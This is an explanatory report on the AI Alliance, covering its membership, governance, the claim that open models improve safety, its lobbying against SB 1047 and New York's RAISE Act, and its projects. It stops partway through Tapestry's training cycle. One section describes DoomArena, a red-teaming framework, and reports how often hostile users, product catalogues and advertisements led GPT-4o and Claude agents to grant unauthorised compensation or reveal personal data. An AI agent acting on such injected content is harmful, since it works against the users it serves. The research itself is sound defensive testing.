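# The AI Alliance and its argument that open AI development serves safety

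## What is the AI Alliance, and who belongs to it?

The AI Alliance is an international coalition of companies, universities, science agencies and nonprofits that promotes openly released AI models and tools. IBM and Meta launched it on 5 December 2023 with more than 50 other organisations, and by 2026 it had over 200 members. They build software and data sets together and campaign on AI policy. The Alliance argues that openness makes AI safer because more people can inspect and improve a model. It has used that argument to oppose proposed safety laws, including in an advertising campaign in New York.

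The alliance launched during a dispute within the AI industry over how openly to release models. OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had appeared a year earlier, let outside developers use its models only with its permission, and Google and Amazon did not let researchers fully download theirs either. Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, reports that the companies gave both competition and safety as their reasons. Advocates of the open approach replied that it spread innovation and let outsiders see how the technology worked. Their opponents feared that anyone could misuse a powerful model once it was released. Darío Gil, then head of IBM's research lab, complained to Weiss that a year of conversation about AI had centred on "a very small number of institutions", but did not name them when asked.

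### What counts as open

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and alter it without asking the developer. A model is closed if the developer keeps the weights private and offers access only through its own service. It is open-weight if anyone may download the weights, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. "Open-source AI" is a stricter, disputed label that also requires a free licence, the code and information about the training data.

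Before the Alliance existed, Meta was criticized for describing Llama 2, the open-weight language model it released in July 2023, as open source. In *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate*, Lazzaro (2023) quotes researchers who called the description "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest". In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which has long set the standard for open-source software, published a definition for AI that requires disclosure about training data. Llama does not meet it, according to The Verge's *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition* (2024).

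The Alliance started without a definition of open-source AI. Sriram Raghavan, a vice-president of AI research at IBM, told Lazzaro that the group had no view yet and would set up a working group to form one, perhaps by sorting models into levels of openness. Fifteen months later, in a March 2025 comment to the US government, the AI Alliance (2025) judged it premature to adopt a formal definition. Instead, it used "open" to describe foundation models (large models that others adapt to many uses) whose weights are public "under a permissive license that allows for research and commercial use".

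This is roughly the definition of an open-weight model, plus a licence condition. It doesn't require anything about training data, so it can include models that the Open Source Initiative would reject. The difference matters for an argument that relies on outside inspection, because people who have only the weights can test and modify a model but cannot directly check what it was trained on.

### The founders and the absentees

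The AI Alliance listed 57 partners and collaborators at its launch. About a third are universities, including Yale, Cornell, ETH Zurich, the University of Tokyo and the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. The chip and hardware makers include AMD, Intel, Cerebras and Dell, and the software firms include Oracle, ServiceNow and Red Hat, which IBM owns. Meta, IBM, Stability AI and Sakana AI build models, and Hugging Face runs the best-known site for sharing them. The public science bodies include the US space agency NASA, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the European physics laboratory CERN and Singapore's Agency for Science, Technology and Research. The nonprofits include the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks, and the Partnership on AI, a forum on responsible AI.

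An organization's presence on this list does not mean it signed on to a policy position. The NSF's director, for instance, welcomed a partnership through one programme, a pilot that gives researchers access to AI resources. The Partnership on AI had Google and Microsoft among its own partners. The AI Alliance stated in a footnote to its 2025 comment to the government that the content was not intended to reflect the views of any particular member.

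OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Nvidia are not on the list. Lazzaro connects the absence of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with their closed approach to development. Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington, says in TechTarget's *IBM, Meta form AI Alliance to promote open AI* that he could not see what Google, Microsoft or Amazon would gain from joining a group "heavily run by Meta". Sweezy (2026), in *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance*, reports that Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, launched a separate coalition in July 2026 with Microsoft, IBM and Dell to build open tools for cyber defence. IBM and Dell have taken part in both alliances.

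The AI Alliance set itself six objectives:

- develop benchmarks, evaluation standards and a catalogue of vetted safety, security and trust tools;
- advance open foundation models, including multilingual and scientific ones;
- widen the range of AI chips in use by supporting the software that runs on them;
- support AI skills and academic research;
- inform the public and policymakers about AI's benefits and risks, and about "precision regulation";
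- encourage open development through new initiatives and events.

The AI Alliance put safety tools first but planned policy work from the start. Anthony Annunziata, IBM's director of AI open innovation, told TechTarget that a working group on safety and trust had already begun to meet and that others would follow, including one on public policy and advocacy.

### What the founders stood to gain

Meta and IBM had different commercial reasons to want open models to succeed. Meta earns its money from consumer services rather than from selling models to businesses. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes Meta as wanting its models distributed as widely as possible and using openness to win over developers and shape the tools they build. A model that many outsiders adopt and improve also weakens rivals who charge for access. Shah told TechTarget that, on what he called the cynical reading, Meta had missed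 its chance to be at the forefront of AI and was getting others to sign up with it. He thought both founders could use the Alliance to stay relevant in a market that one or two companies would probably dominate.

IBM's interest is in the platforms that govern and connect AI models, which it sells. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, argues that foundation models keep overtaking one another and must become interchangeable, so that the value moves to these platforms, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Arvind Krishna AMA at IBM Think 2026* (2026). Cheap and plentiful models therefore suit IBM well. Open-weight models are one way to get them, but not the only way, and IBM's business does not depend on open models winning. In August 2026 IBM (2026) announced a partnership with OpenAI to deploy that company's AI for banks, governments, telecoms firms and retailers.

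The smaller founders had their own motives. The objective on chips obviously benefits AMD, Intel and Cerebras, which compete with Nvidia and need software that runs well on their hardware. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office work, told TechTarget that it wanted to give customers a choice of language models. These firms would have had good reason to promote open models even if openness made no difference to safety, though their motives do not count against the safety argument itself.

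### From coalition to trade association

For its first year and a half the Alliance was a loose collaboration. Gil told Weiss at the launch that the members were still working out how to govern it and that it might lead to an external nonprofit. In June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025), which by then had more than 180 member organisations, announced that it had incorporated as two separate organisations. The first, now called the AI Alliance Community, is a research and education body under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which covers charities and allows them only limited lobbying. The AI Alliance Association is a trade association under section 501(c)(6), which allows far more lobbying.

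The AI Alliance assigns safety research, evaluation, open data and education to the Community. The Association is responsible for advocacy with industry and government and for building models, agents and applications. The 2025 announcement described the Community as a registered 501(c)(3) organisation, but its application for tax-exempt status was still pending in November 2026, according to a notice on the AI Alliance's *Blogs* page.

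Companies and industry-aligned nonprofits pay dues to the Association, and what they pay determines their say over policy. On a membership page from July 2026 the AI Alliance offered four tiers:

| Tier | Who it is for | Formal role in policy |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | Anchor sponsors | A seat on the policy steering committee |
| Gold | Event sponsors | A vote for the policy committee |
| Silver | Companies with more than 100 people | None listed |
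| Start-up and small business | Small firms and industry-aligned nonprofits | None listed |

The dues pay for four lines of work through 2026 and 2027. The Association plans a public awareness campaign, a series of explainers on key topics, and "targeted education" for Congress, the administration and federal agencies. It also plans an AI policy framework modelled on the *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, the Clinton administration's light-touch plan for the early internet. In an August 2026 post, the AI Alliance gave the Association the further purpose of raising money for open-source projects and nonprofit AI initiatives.

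Association members automatically join the Community. Nothing in the published tiers suggests that Community members automatically join the Association, or that a university or science agency in the Community votes on policy. So a committee of the Alliance's larger corporate sponsors formally decides its position on a bill, though its members also include NASA and some of the world's leading universities.

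### Who runs it now, and who has left

Under the June 2025 plan, IBM and Meta were to co-chair both boards. Annunziata took IBM's seat, and the AI Alliance identified Meta's co-chair only as "a representative from Meta". The other seats on the Community's board went to MLCommons, ETH Zurich, the web archive Common Crawl and the data company BrightQuery. The other seats on the Association's board went to Aitomatic, an industrial AI firm, and ServiceNow.

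Meta's seats on the AI Alliance's two boards seem never to have had a publicly named occupant. In April 2026 the Alliance's *Leadership* page still listed Meta's representative on both boards as "To be announced". By June the Alliance had removed Meta from both lists, and ETH Zurich no longer appeared on the Community's. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, had joined the Community's board by August, but he had already left Meta to co-found a start-up, AMI Labs, and does not represent Meta.

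IBM's position changed later in the year. In August, the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page showed Annunziata as chairman of the Community and as the only listed member of the Association's board. In late November, the page no longer included him. It listed five people for the Community, none of them as chair and none from IBM or Meta, and nobody for the Association. The Alliance does not appear to have explained the changes publicly, and they may be partly due to an out-of-date web page. IBM is still involved, since the Alliance's lead for Europe works at IBM Research in Zurich. As of November 2026, it is unclear who heads the body that handles the Alliance's policy work.

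Membership has since grown. The AI Alliance (2026) reported more than 200 organisations in 29 countries in April 2026, and Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*, an invitation to a briefing that July, gave a figure of 205. These totals don't show whether any members have left. The ten companies that the AI Alliance displayed on the Association's page in July, including Meta and IBM, were all founders, so the main corporate members appeared to be still involved at that point. It is harder to tell whether every university and agency from 2023 is still taking part.

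Meta was still a listed member in July 2026 but no longer held a board seat. The AI Alliance kept Meta's launch statement on its home page in November, but this is weak evidence of Meta's current involvement because Nick Clegg, who gave the statement, left the company in 2025.

### What Meta has released since

Meta's approach to open releases has changed more than its membership in the Alliance. After Llama 2, it released the weights of Llama 3 in 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. But in July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

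Llama 4 had fallen well behind its rivals, and Meta assigned a new team led by Alexandr Wang to work on a successor. In April 2026 Axios reported that Meta planned to eventually release open versions of the new models, but wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and to check first that a release did not add new levels of safety risk. Some of the largest models would stay closed. The Chinese company Alibaba had also recently held back its most powerful models.

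The new family is called Muse Spark. In an August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg promised to open version 1.2 and several models called Muse Glimmer, and asked Washington to ease restrictions on American developers' training data. International Business Times' *Meta Shares Rise After Open Sourcing a Powerful AI* (2026) presents the move as a challenge to Chinese open models. Meta released the weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as version 1.2. The model has 816 billion parameters but can run on two desktop computers.

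Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes open releases as part of how safety work advances across the field, which is the Alliance's argument in brief. But it adds that open weights carry considerations of their own, and that Meta gave this model additional safety training for that reason. The licence's "limited commercial terms" let "many developers" use the model for free, which implies that some may not. Whether those terms are permissive enough to count as "open" under the Alliance's 2025 definition is debatable.

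## How does the Alliance argue that openness makes AI safer, and what does it ask of lawmakers?

The Alliance made its most detailed case in September 2024, in a comment to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's AI Safety Institute had drafted guidelines (NIST AI 800-1) on preventing the misuse of "dual-use" foundation models, which could help with serious harm as well as ordinary work. The draft assigned most of the work to a model's original developer. The Alliance replied that some of the recommended practices did not fit models that anyone can download, and it defended open models partly by arguing that they are safer.

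### The safety argument

The Alliance mainly argues that open models improve safety "through greater transparency and access". Outsiders can examine an open model for "vulnerabilities that might be hidden in closed models". As more people test and refine the model, it becomes more reliable for everyone. People make the same argument for open-source software, where any programmer can read the code and report a bug.

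For this to work, people with the right skills have to look for flaws, and the fixes have to reach whoever runs the model. The Alliance mostly assumes both will happen. A developer who learns of a flaw in an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but cannot recall the copies others have already downloaded.

The AI Alliance also argues that open models are easier to study, and that the research can reveal weaknesses "applicable to all models". This benefits the whole field, including users of closed models. Outside researchers can retrain an open model or measure what happens inside it, which they normally can't do with a closed one. But a new release doesn't necessarily help, because researchers might learn most of what they need from models that are already public, and attackers can study the shared weaknesses too.

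The Alliance adds in its comment that open models "mitigate monoculture and market concentration". It lists this as a general benefit and doesn't develop it into a safety argument, but one could be made. If hospitals, banks and government agencies all depend on the same two or three models, one flaw or outage could affect all of them. Meta, IBM and 30 other companies and industry groups made this argument in a joint statement on open-weight models in July 2026. They warned that relying on a few closed models could create single points of failure, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Openness does not guarantee variety, however, because thousands of products built on one popular open model could share its flaws.

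Finally, the AI Alliance warned NIST that an excessive focus on risk would deter responsible developers while "less responsible developers", perhaps under different rules, kept releasing advanced and possibly less safe models. It added that these models might not "align with democratic values", which suggests that it had foreign competitors in mind, though it named none. This would be a reason to regulate closed developers lightly as well as open ones. Its strength depends on how many responsible developers regulation would deter, and the Alliance gave no estimate.

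### Who should be responsible

The AI Alliance's first request to NIST was to spread responsibility beyond the original developer. It said that an organisation building a product on someone else's model typically defines the task, chooses a model, gathers data, adapts the model, corrects its behaviour, assesses the risks and monitors the result in use. Different organisations may handle different steps, and each step can add or reduce risk.

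The risk also depends on what the product is for. The Alliance compared using a model to summarise a restaurant's lunch options with using it to summarise potential threats from a terrorist organisation. The technical task is the same, but a mistake matters far more in the second case. A model's developer cannot foresee every use of it, so the Alliance wanted duties to fall on whoever can best reduce a given risk, often the downstream developer. The Alliance's *Open Innovation Principles for AI* similarly makes safety the responsibility of "everyone in the AI supply chain".

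The example is convincing for accidents. The agency that reads the threat summaries knows how much harm an error would do and can check them accordingly. But NIST's guidelines were about misuse, and the example has little bearing on people who intend harm. Someone who downloads a model to get help with a weapon is the downstream user, and will not apply safeguards against themselves. The Alliance acknowledged elsewhere in its comment that misuse can be deliberate as well as accidental, but didn't explain how its division of duties would deal with deliberate misuse.

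Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, makes this objection in its defence of New York's RAISE Act. It argues that foundation models can write malicious code or help to develop a biological weapon "entirely on their own", without anyone building a product around them. A law that exempted their developers would therefore miss a major source of risk. The Alliance's own principle seems to support the same conclusion. If duties belong to whoever can best reduce a risk, then for some kinds of deliberate misuse they belong to the original developer, who chooses the training data and decides whether to release the weights.

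### What the Alliance accepts and rejects

The Alliance did not ask NIST to leave developers of open models alone. It went through the draft's seven objectives and proposed a version of each that it thought these developers could meet:

| NIST's objective | What the Alliance proposed |
|---|---|
| Anticipate misuse | Identify the most significant risks, with NIST's guidance on where to look |
| Plan for it | Concentrate on the risks that the developer is best equipped to reduce |
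| Prevent theft of the model | Apply confidentiality rules only to proprietary models |
| Measure the risk | NIST should supply a framework for measuring it |
| Manage the risk before release | Attack the model in tests, fine-tune it for safety, and provide user guides and safety tools |
| Respond to misuse after release | Collect feedback on harmful outputs, run bug bounties and keep improving the model |
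| Be transparent | Allow a choice of methods, including existing public evaluations |

The AI Alliance rejected recommendations that developers be able to monitor how people use a model, moderate its behaviour after release or withdraw access. It called these "inconsistent with the very nature of open foundation models", arguing that much of the models' value comes from the lack of central control. It suggested that other participants could carry out some of these practices more easily. It also complained that NIST expected developers to follow safety protocols that nobody had yet established, and asked the agency to recommend research on them instead. It wanted NIST to judge models by their marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing technology makes possible.

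The Alliance made its most important concession in the passage on testing before release. It wrote that developers of open models should train them to behave safely but "cannot control how others may choose to use or modify their work". This limits what the measures in the table can achieve. Safety tuning, user guides and bug bounties help a downstream developer who wants a safe product, but they do much less to stop someone who wants a dangerous one and can alter the weights.

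NIST published a second draft in January 2025, and the AI Alliance says the agency adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy, in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), welcomed the expanded guidance for others in the supply chain and said that several changes matched its own earlier feedback. Sharing responsibility more widely evidently had support beyond the Alliance, so it is hard to know how much of the change the Alliance caused.

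### From safety to growth

In March 2025, six months after writing to NIST, the Alliance responded to the Trump administration's request for ideas for an AI Action Plan. This time it argued mainly that open models are good for the American economy. It cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that widespread adoption of foundation models could raise US productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year, and a McKinsey estimate of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion in worldwide economic gains. Both estimates cover foundation models in general, open and closed. For openness specifically, the Alliance argued that free models push down prices, let small firms build their own products and spread the gains more widely.

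It had several requests:

- federal agencies should not prefer proprietary models, and should prioritise open ones where feasible;
- Congress should make the National AI Research Resource, a programme that gives researchers computing power and data, permanent;
- the government should not impose export controls on open models, which the Alliance said would hurt American firms without stopping adversaries from building their own AI.

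The comment still addressed safety. It urged the government to retain its experts on national security risks, invest in facilities for joint testing with industry and keep improving evaluations. But it did not argue that openness itself makes models safer, perhaps because of its audience. NIST had asked about misuse, while the new administration was more interested in keeping the United States ahead.

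In its mission statement, the AI Alliance still promises to make AI "safer and more trustworthy" through open data, evaluation and safety research, but it does not seem to have restated the safety argument in a policy statement in 2026. Its main campaign of the year is for a "fully open source sovereign AI foundation", with targets that include more than $100 million in funding and 500 contributing organisations, according to its page for its trade association.

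Meta and IBM, which founded the Alliance, repeated the argument in a joint statement in July 2026 that Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI also supported. Xinhua reports that the signatories added that attackers increasingly use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. They were also franker about the drawbacks than the Alliance had been with NIST, acknowledging "real and distinct risks" because developers cannot control weights once they are released, and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

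### California's SB 1047

The Alliance first took its case to a state legislature in May 2024, when it publicly raised concerns about SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test for catastrophic risks and guard against them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described the June version, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training, a developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable. The state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's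 development cost for a first violation.

After the legislature passed the bill, the AI Alliance supported a veto. It argued that the bill would burden open-source development, limit start-ups' access to advanced models and make start-ups more reliant on proprietary systems. It said it supported "thoughtful AI regulation", but in its statement it did not propose amendments or argue that open models are safer.

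The Alliance's concern about open models had some basis in the version of the bill it first opposed. In the mid-May version, a developer could modify another developer's model indefinitely without taking over liability for it. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* counts this among the bill's real problems. By June, the bill treated anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations as the developer of a new one. The shutdown duty applied only to models the developer controlled, and the committee's analysts wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy" about kill switches.

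The June text still required open developers to take reasonable steps to prevent critical harm from lightly modified versions of their models, including copies with the safeguards removed. A closed developer can largely prevent such modifications by keeping the weights private. For an open developer, complying could mean not releasing a dangerous model, which supporters of the bill would say was the intended effect.

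Alliance members did not all take the same approach. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to the bill's author in August that they supported the goal of responsible AI development but wanted changes to protect the open-source community. Hugging Face is a founding member of the Alliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act revived the dispute in 2025. The version that legislators passed in June required large developers to write safety plans and report serious incidents. It also barred them from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain causes such as a biological weapon.

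On 10 June, two days before the state Senate passed the bill, the AI Alliance (2025) wrote to the leaders of both houses through its trade association. It called the duties "unworkable" and predicted "a de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York. Its central objection, which followed from what it had told NIST, was that developers would have to anticipate and prevent malicious uses of their models, even though the people who deploy open models control how they are used. The Alliance expected developers to respond by forbidding New York companies to use their free models, leaving those companies to pay for alternatives or settle for outdated technology.

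The Alliance argued that the bill would not improve safety. It called the required safety protocol "busy work" that would distract developers from the risk management they already do. It also objected to using the amount of computing power to decide which models the bill covers, because smaller and more efficient models already compete with the largest ones. This criticism of the threshold is reasonable, but it would support covering more models as easily as covering fewer.

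Encode answered most of these points in a general rebuttal to the bill's opponents that does not name the Alliance. Encode said the bill has "no requirements that are incompatible with open source AI". It said the cybersecurity rules applied only to models within the developer's control, and the bill did not address responsibility for derivative models. Developers would have to report how they tested for a narrow set of very severe harms, but would not have to predict every misuse. Encode also pointed out that opponents of earlier New York technology laws had wrongly predicted that companies would leave.

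Encode is right that the bill did not prohibit open models, and "de facto ban" looks like an exaggeration. But the rule against unreasonable risk could have affected open releases more than closed ones, since an open developer cannot monitor users or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. The rule would have stopped a release only if the danger was severe. The Alliance's prediction of a ban on large open models is therefore hard to reconcile with its claim that openness makes them safer, unless the problem was legal uncertainty rather than the models themselves. The Alliance did complain about unclear standards, and Encode replied that "unreasonable risk" is a familiar test in other areas of law.

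#### The advertisements

The Alliance began advertising against New York's RAISE Act on 23 November 2025, while Governor Kathy Hochul was deciding whether to sign it. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025), an article in The Verge, used Meta's Ad Library to estimate that the campaign cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. The advertisements were titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth" and claimed that the bill would slow a technology sector with 400,000 jobs in the state. They called for "open, trustworthy" AI development but did not argue that openness makes AI safer.

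Field asked nine of the Alliance's member universities and engineering schools, including Cornell, New York University and Carnegie Mellon, whether they knew they had been part of the campaign. Only Northeastern replied, and it had not commented by publication. The lack of comment doesn't show whether the schools knew about the advertisements or agreed with them, but it leaves the Alliance without visible academic support for a campaign it ran under a name it shares with them.

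#### What became law

Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating major changes with legislators. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that she had proposed a replacement that copied California's SB 53, a lighter safety law Newsom had signed earlier that year, almost word for word. The agreed version dropped the ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and Field reports that it reduced the fines.

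Developers must still write safety plans. They must also report threatening incidents within 72 hours and pay a fee to register with a new state office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025). The law takes effect in January 2027. The Alliance's side got rid of the rule most likely to block an open release, but not the paperwork the Alliance had called useless. Supporters of the bill were divided over the result. More than 150 parents had asked Hochul to sign it unchanged, while The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which had campaigned for the bill, called the result a victory over "Big Tech super PACs".

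The RAISE Act had many other opponents, some with far more money. The American Innovators Network, another industry group, spent between $57,000 and almost $70,000 on Facebook advertisements that summer, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like RAISE. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, ran advertisements against the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress. By June 2026, groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic had spent more than $15 million for and against him, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), though that money was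 spent on his election rather than on the bill.

Andrew Gounardes, the Senate sponsor, told the San Francisco Public Press that he felt "a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the negotiations. He named Andreessen Horowitz and mentioned industry groups without identifying them. The Alliance may have been one of those groups. It is unknown whether its letter or advertisements changed the final law.

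## What has the Alliance built, and how much of it concerns safety?

The Alliance's projects include guides, testing software, data sets, specialised models and, since April 2026, an attempt to train a large open model across several countries. Only a minority concern safety. In October 2026 its catalogue listed 22 projects, five of them under "Safety and Governance". One is a collection of resources on using AI in teaching and research. The other four help developers test AI applications or learn what to test for.

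### How projects enter the Alliance

The AI Alliance has two tiers of project. It owns and manages core projects, while supported projects stay under the control of the member that brought them in. The supported tier lets a company contribute software without transferring its intellectual property or submitting to a committee.

Members apply to bring a project into the Alliance. According to the AI Alliance Association, projects in both tiers get help with finding customers, marketing and public education, and core projects also get full infrastructure support. Gold members of the Association are entitled to support for one project and Platinum members for several, so dues buy help with a company's own software as well as a say over policy.

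The tiers show who controls a project now, but not always who started it. For example, the Alliance runs a safety leaderboard that is a copy of IBM software. DoomArena, the safety tool with the fullest published results, belongs to ServiceNow.

### The guide and the evaluation projects

*The AI Trust and Safety User Guide* is a core AI Alliance project for people new to the subject. It introduces the main concepts through contributions from various experts, then recommends ways to meet a particular application's needs. In *AI Safety, Governance, and Education*, an overview of safety work, the Alliance tells newcomers to start with the guide and then use its other projects to put the advice into practice.

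Three of those are core projects on evaluation. "Evaluation Is for Everyone" helps developers find suitable safety tests, and the "Evaluation Reference Stack" packages the software needed to run them. "Testing Generative AI Agent Applications" adapts evaluation methods to check whether an application does what its designers intended. Programmers normally test software by checking that a given input always produces the same output, but a language model may answer the same question differently each time. The testing project is useful, though it is as much about reliability as safety.

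There is little sign of outside use of the AI Alliance's evaluation work. In mid-December 2025, its repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, *trust-safety-evals*, had 12 stars (users' bookmarks) and two forks (copies made to work on). Companies can use software without starring or forking it, but these are small numbers for a coalition of 200 organisations.

The Alliance also asked its members what the available tools didn't cover. In the Alliance's paper *The State of Open Source Trust*, they named autonomous agents, the trustworthiness of data and supply chains, systemic risk, and evaluation for particular uses. The application-testing project addresses evaluation for particular uses, DoomArena covers agents, and a separate initiative covers data. None of the listed safety projects is about systemic risk.

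### Safety BAT

Safety BAT is a leaderboard that rates safety benchmarks rather than AI models. BAT stands for "benchmark agreement testing". The software measures how closely each benchmark agrees with an aggregate of many others. If most benchmarks rank model A above B and B above C, a benchmark that produces the same order agrees with them closely.

The main output is a score for each benchmark. The AI Alliance's *SafetyBAT Leaderboard* guide defines this as a z-score, which measures how far a benchmark's agreement lies above or below the average:

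z = (the benchmark's agreement − average agreement) ÷ standard deviation

A score of +1 means the benchmark agrees with the aggregate one standard deviation more than is typical. A developer could use the scores to replace a slow or expensive benchmark with a cheaper one that gives similar results, or with one that can run privately.

However, Safety BAT is better at finding substitutes for existing tests than at showing whether those tests are any good, because benchmarks can agree with one another without being accurate. A group of benchmarks with the same blind spot would score well, and a new benchmark could score badly because it detects a danger the others miss.

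The AI Alliance's *Safety BAT* runs on IBM's BenchBench, software the Alliance did not write. The file history of the Alliance's copy, *safetybat*, suggests that by August 2025 nobody had updated the code for about nine months.

### DoomArena

DoomArena tests whether attackers can make an AI agent act against its user. An agent is a model that takes actions, such as browsing a website or changing a flight booking. As it works, it reads material that strangers may have written. ServiceNow researchers built DoomArena with colleagues at the University of Washington and Polytechnique Montréal, and it is a supported project.

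Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe *DoomArena* as a framework rather than a benchmark. It adds an attacker to existing tests of agents' abilities. The tester specifies which part of the situation is hostile (such as the user, a shop's product catalogue or an advertisement on a web page), which attack to use and what counts as success. The same attack can then run in several settings without being rewritten.

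The framework measures how often the attack succeeds, how often the agent completes its task without an attack, how often it does so during an attack, and how often the attack and the task both succeed. The last measure, which the researchers call the stealth rate, matters because a user who gets the result they asked for has little reason to suspect that anything went wrong.

They tried it on customer-service agents with 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, and on web agents with 114 tasks on a copy of the discussion site Reddit. These were the attack success rates without any added defence:

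| Setting | Hostile element | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | User seeking unauthorised compensation | 29.3% | 2.7% |
| Retail service | Catalogue seeking personal data | 34.8% | 39.1% |
| Retail service | User and catalogue | 70.8% | 39.5% |
| Discussion site | Banner advertisements | 80.7% | 60.5% |
| Discussion site | Pop-up advertisements | 97.4% | 88.5% |
| Discussion site | Both kinds of advertisement | 98.2% | 96.4% |

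Neither model was safer in every setting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the hostile airline customer much better than GPT-4o but revealed personal data slightly more often. The combined retail attack figures are not quite comparable with the others because Boisvert and colleagues counted only trials in which the conditions for both attacks arose. In the retail tests with a hostile catalogue, the stealth rate was 14.8% for GPT-4o and 18.0% for Claude.

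The defences were disappointing. Llama Guard, a safety filter from Meta, detected none of the customer-service attacks, though the researchers had set it to flag only one of its 14 categories of unsafe content. Using GPT-4o as a judge worked better, reducing the hostile catalogue's success rate against Claude from 39.1% to 11.3%, but the share of tasks Claude completed under attack also fell, from 48.4% to 27.2%. On the discussion site, the judge stopped every banner attack, but the agents completed none of their tasks because the system abandons a task as soon as the judge detects an attack.

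OpenAI and Anthropic released these models in 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how vulnerable today's agents are, but the method will stay useful for longer. DoomArena is also openly shared safety software that works on closed models, which is relevant to whether the benefits of open tools depend on open weights. It is less clear whether the Alliance has contributed much to DoomArena's development or use. The AI Alliance's overview of safety work includes the project, but the main site's catalogue did not list it in October 2026.

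### Data with documented origins

The Open Trusted Data Initiative, a core project, catalogues data sets with clear licences and documented histories. The AI Alliance scores each data set for trust using a standard description of where the data came from, how it was processed and what it is useful for. According to the AI Alliance's *Open Models and Data Projects*, the initiative also includes work on turning scientific PDFs into training data with Docling, an IBM document-processing tool.

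In the call for data for its new training project, for example, the Alliance requires contributors to document the data's owner and origin, licence, privacy status, quality, country and permitted uses. A developer could use these details to exclude a data set that contains personal records, or to find one that it can legally use for testing but not for training.

The Alliance's data work comes closest to fixing a weakness in its safety argument, because outsiders could inspect a model built from documented data more thoroughly than one released as weights alone. But the catalogue does not reveal the training data of models that members have already released, and most of its stated benefits are legal and commercial. OpenMined, a group that builds tools for sharing data responsibly, said it joined because of the Alliance's attention to data, which is evidence of outside interest but not of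 use.

### Other projects

Most of the remaining projects have little to do with safety. The Alliance developed SemiKong, a language model for the semiconductor industry, with Aitomatic, Tokyo Electron and the Vietnamese company FPT Software. ServiceNow brought in GEO-Bench, now in its second version, which tests models that interpret satellite images and other observations of the Earth. SYNTH is a core project to create artificial training text in many languages, especially those with little existing material. CUBE, also a core project, gives incompatible benchmarks a common wrapper so that developers can run them all in the same way. The Alliance labels CUBE as safety work, among other things, but it could make any kind of test easier to run, including safety tests.

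### Project Tapestry

Tapestry, one of the Alliance's core projects, is now its most ambitious. The Alliance launched it on 8 April 2026 and announced LeCun as chief science advisor to both the project and the Alliance. Institutions in different countries are to train one open model together without giving up their data. Each can then adapt the model into a version it owns and controls, which the Alliance calls a "sovereign derivative". Tapestry takes up much of the Alliance's attention. In November 2026, four of the five latest posts on the Alliance's blog were about Tapestry or sovereign AI.

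The case for it is mainly about control. LeCun argues in the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* that open weights let people use a model but not help make it, since a few companies still choose the data and the design. This is a notable concession because the Alliance defines "open" by the weights and the licence.

#### One round of training

Wampler (2026), in *Consortium Training*, compares the method to the way phones can learn to recognise faces. Each phone trains a model on its owner's photographs and sends back only what the model has learned. Tapestry would do this with dozens of large computing centres instead of millions of phones. In a design document, the AI Alliance (2026) describes a repeating cycle:

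1. A central coordinator sends every partner the current shared model.
2. Each partner trains the whole model on its own data and computers, for hundreds or thousands of steps.
3. The partner subtracts the old weights from the new ones and returns the difference.
4. The coordinator combines the differences, updates the shared model and sends it out again.

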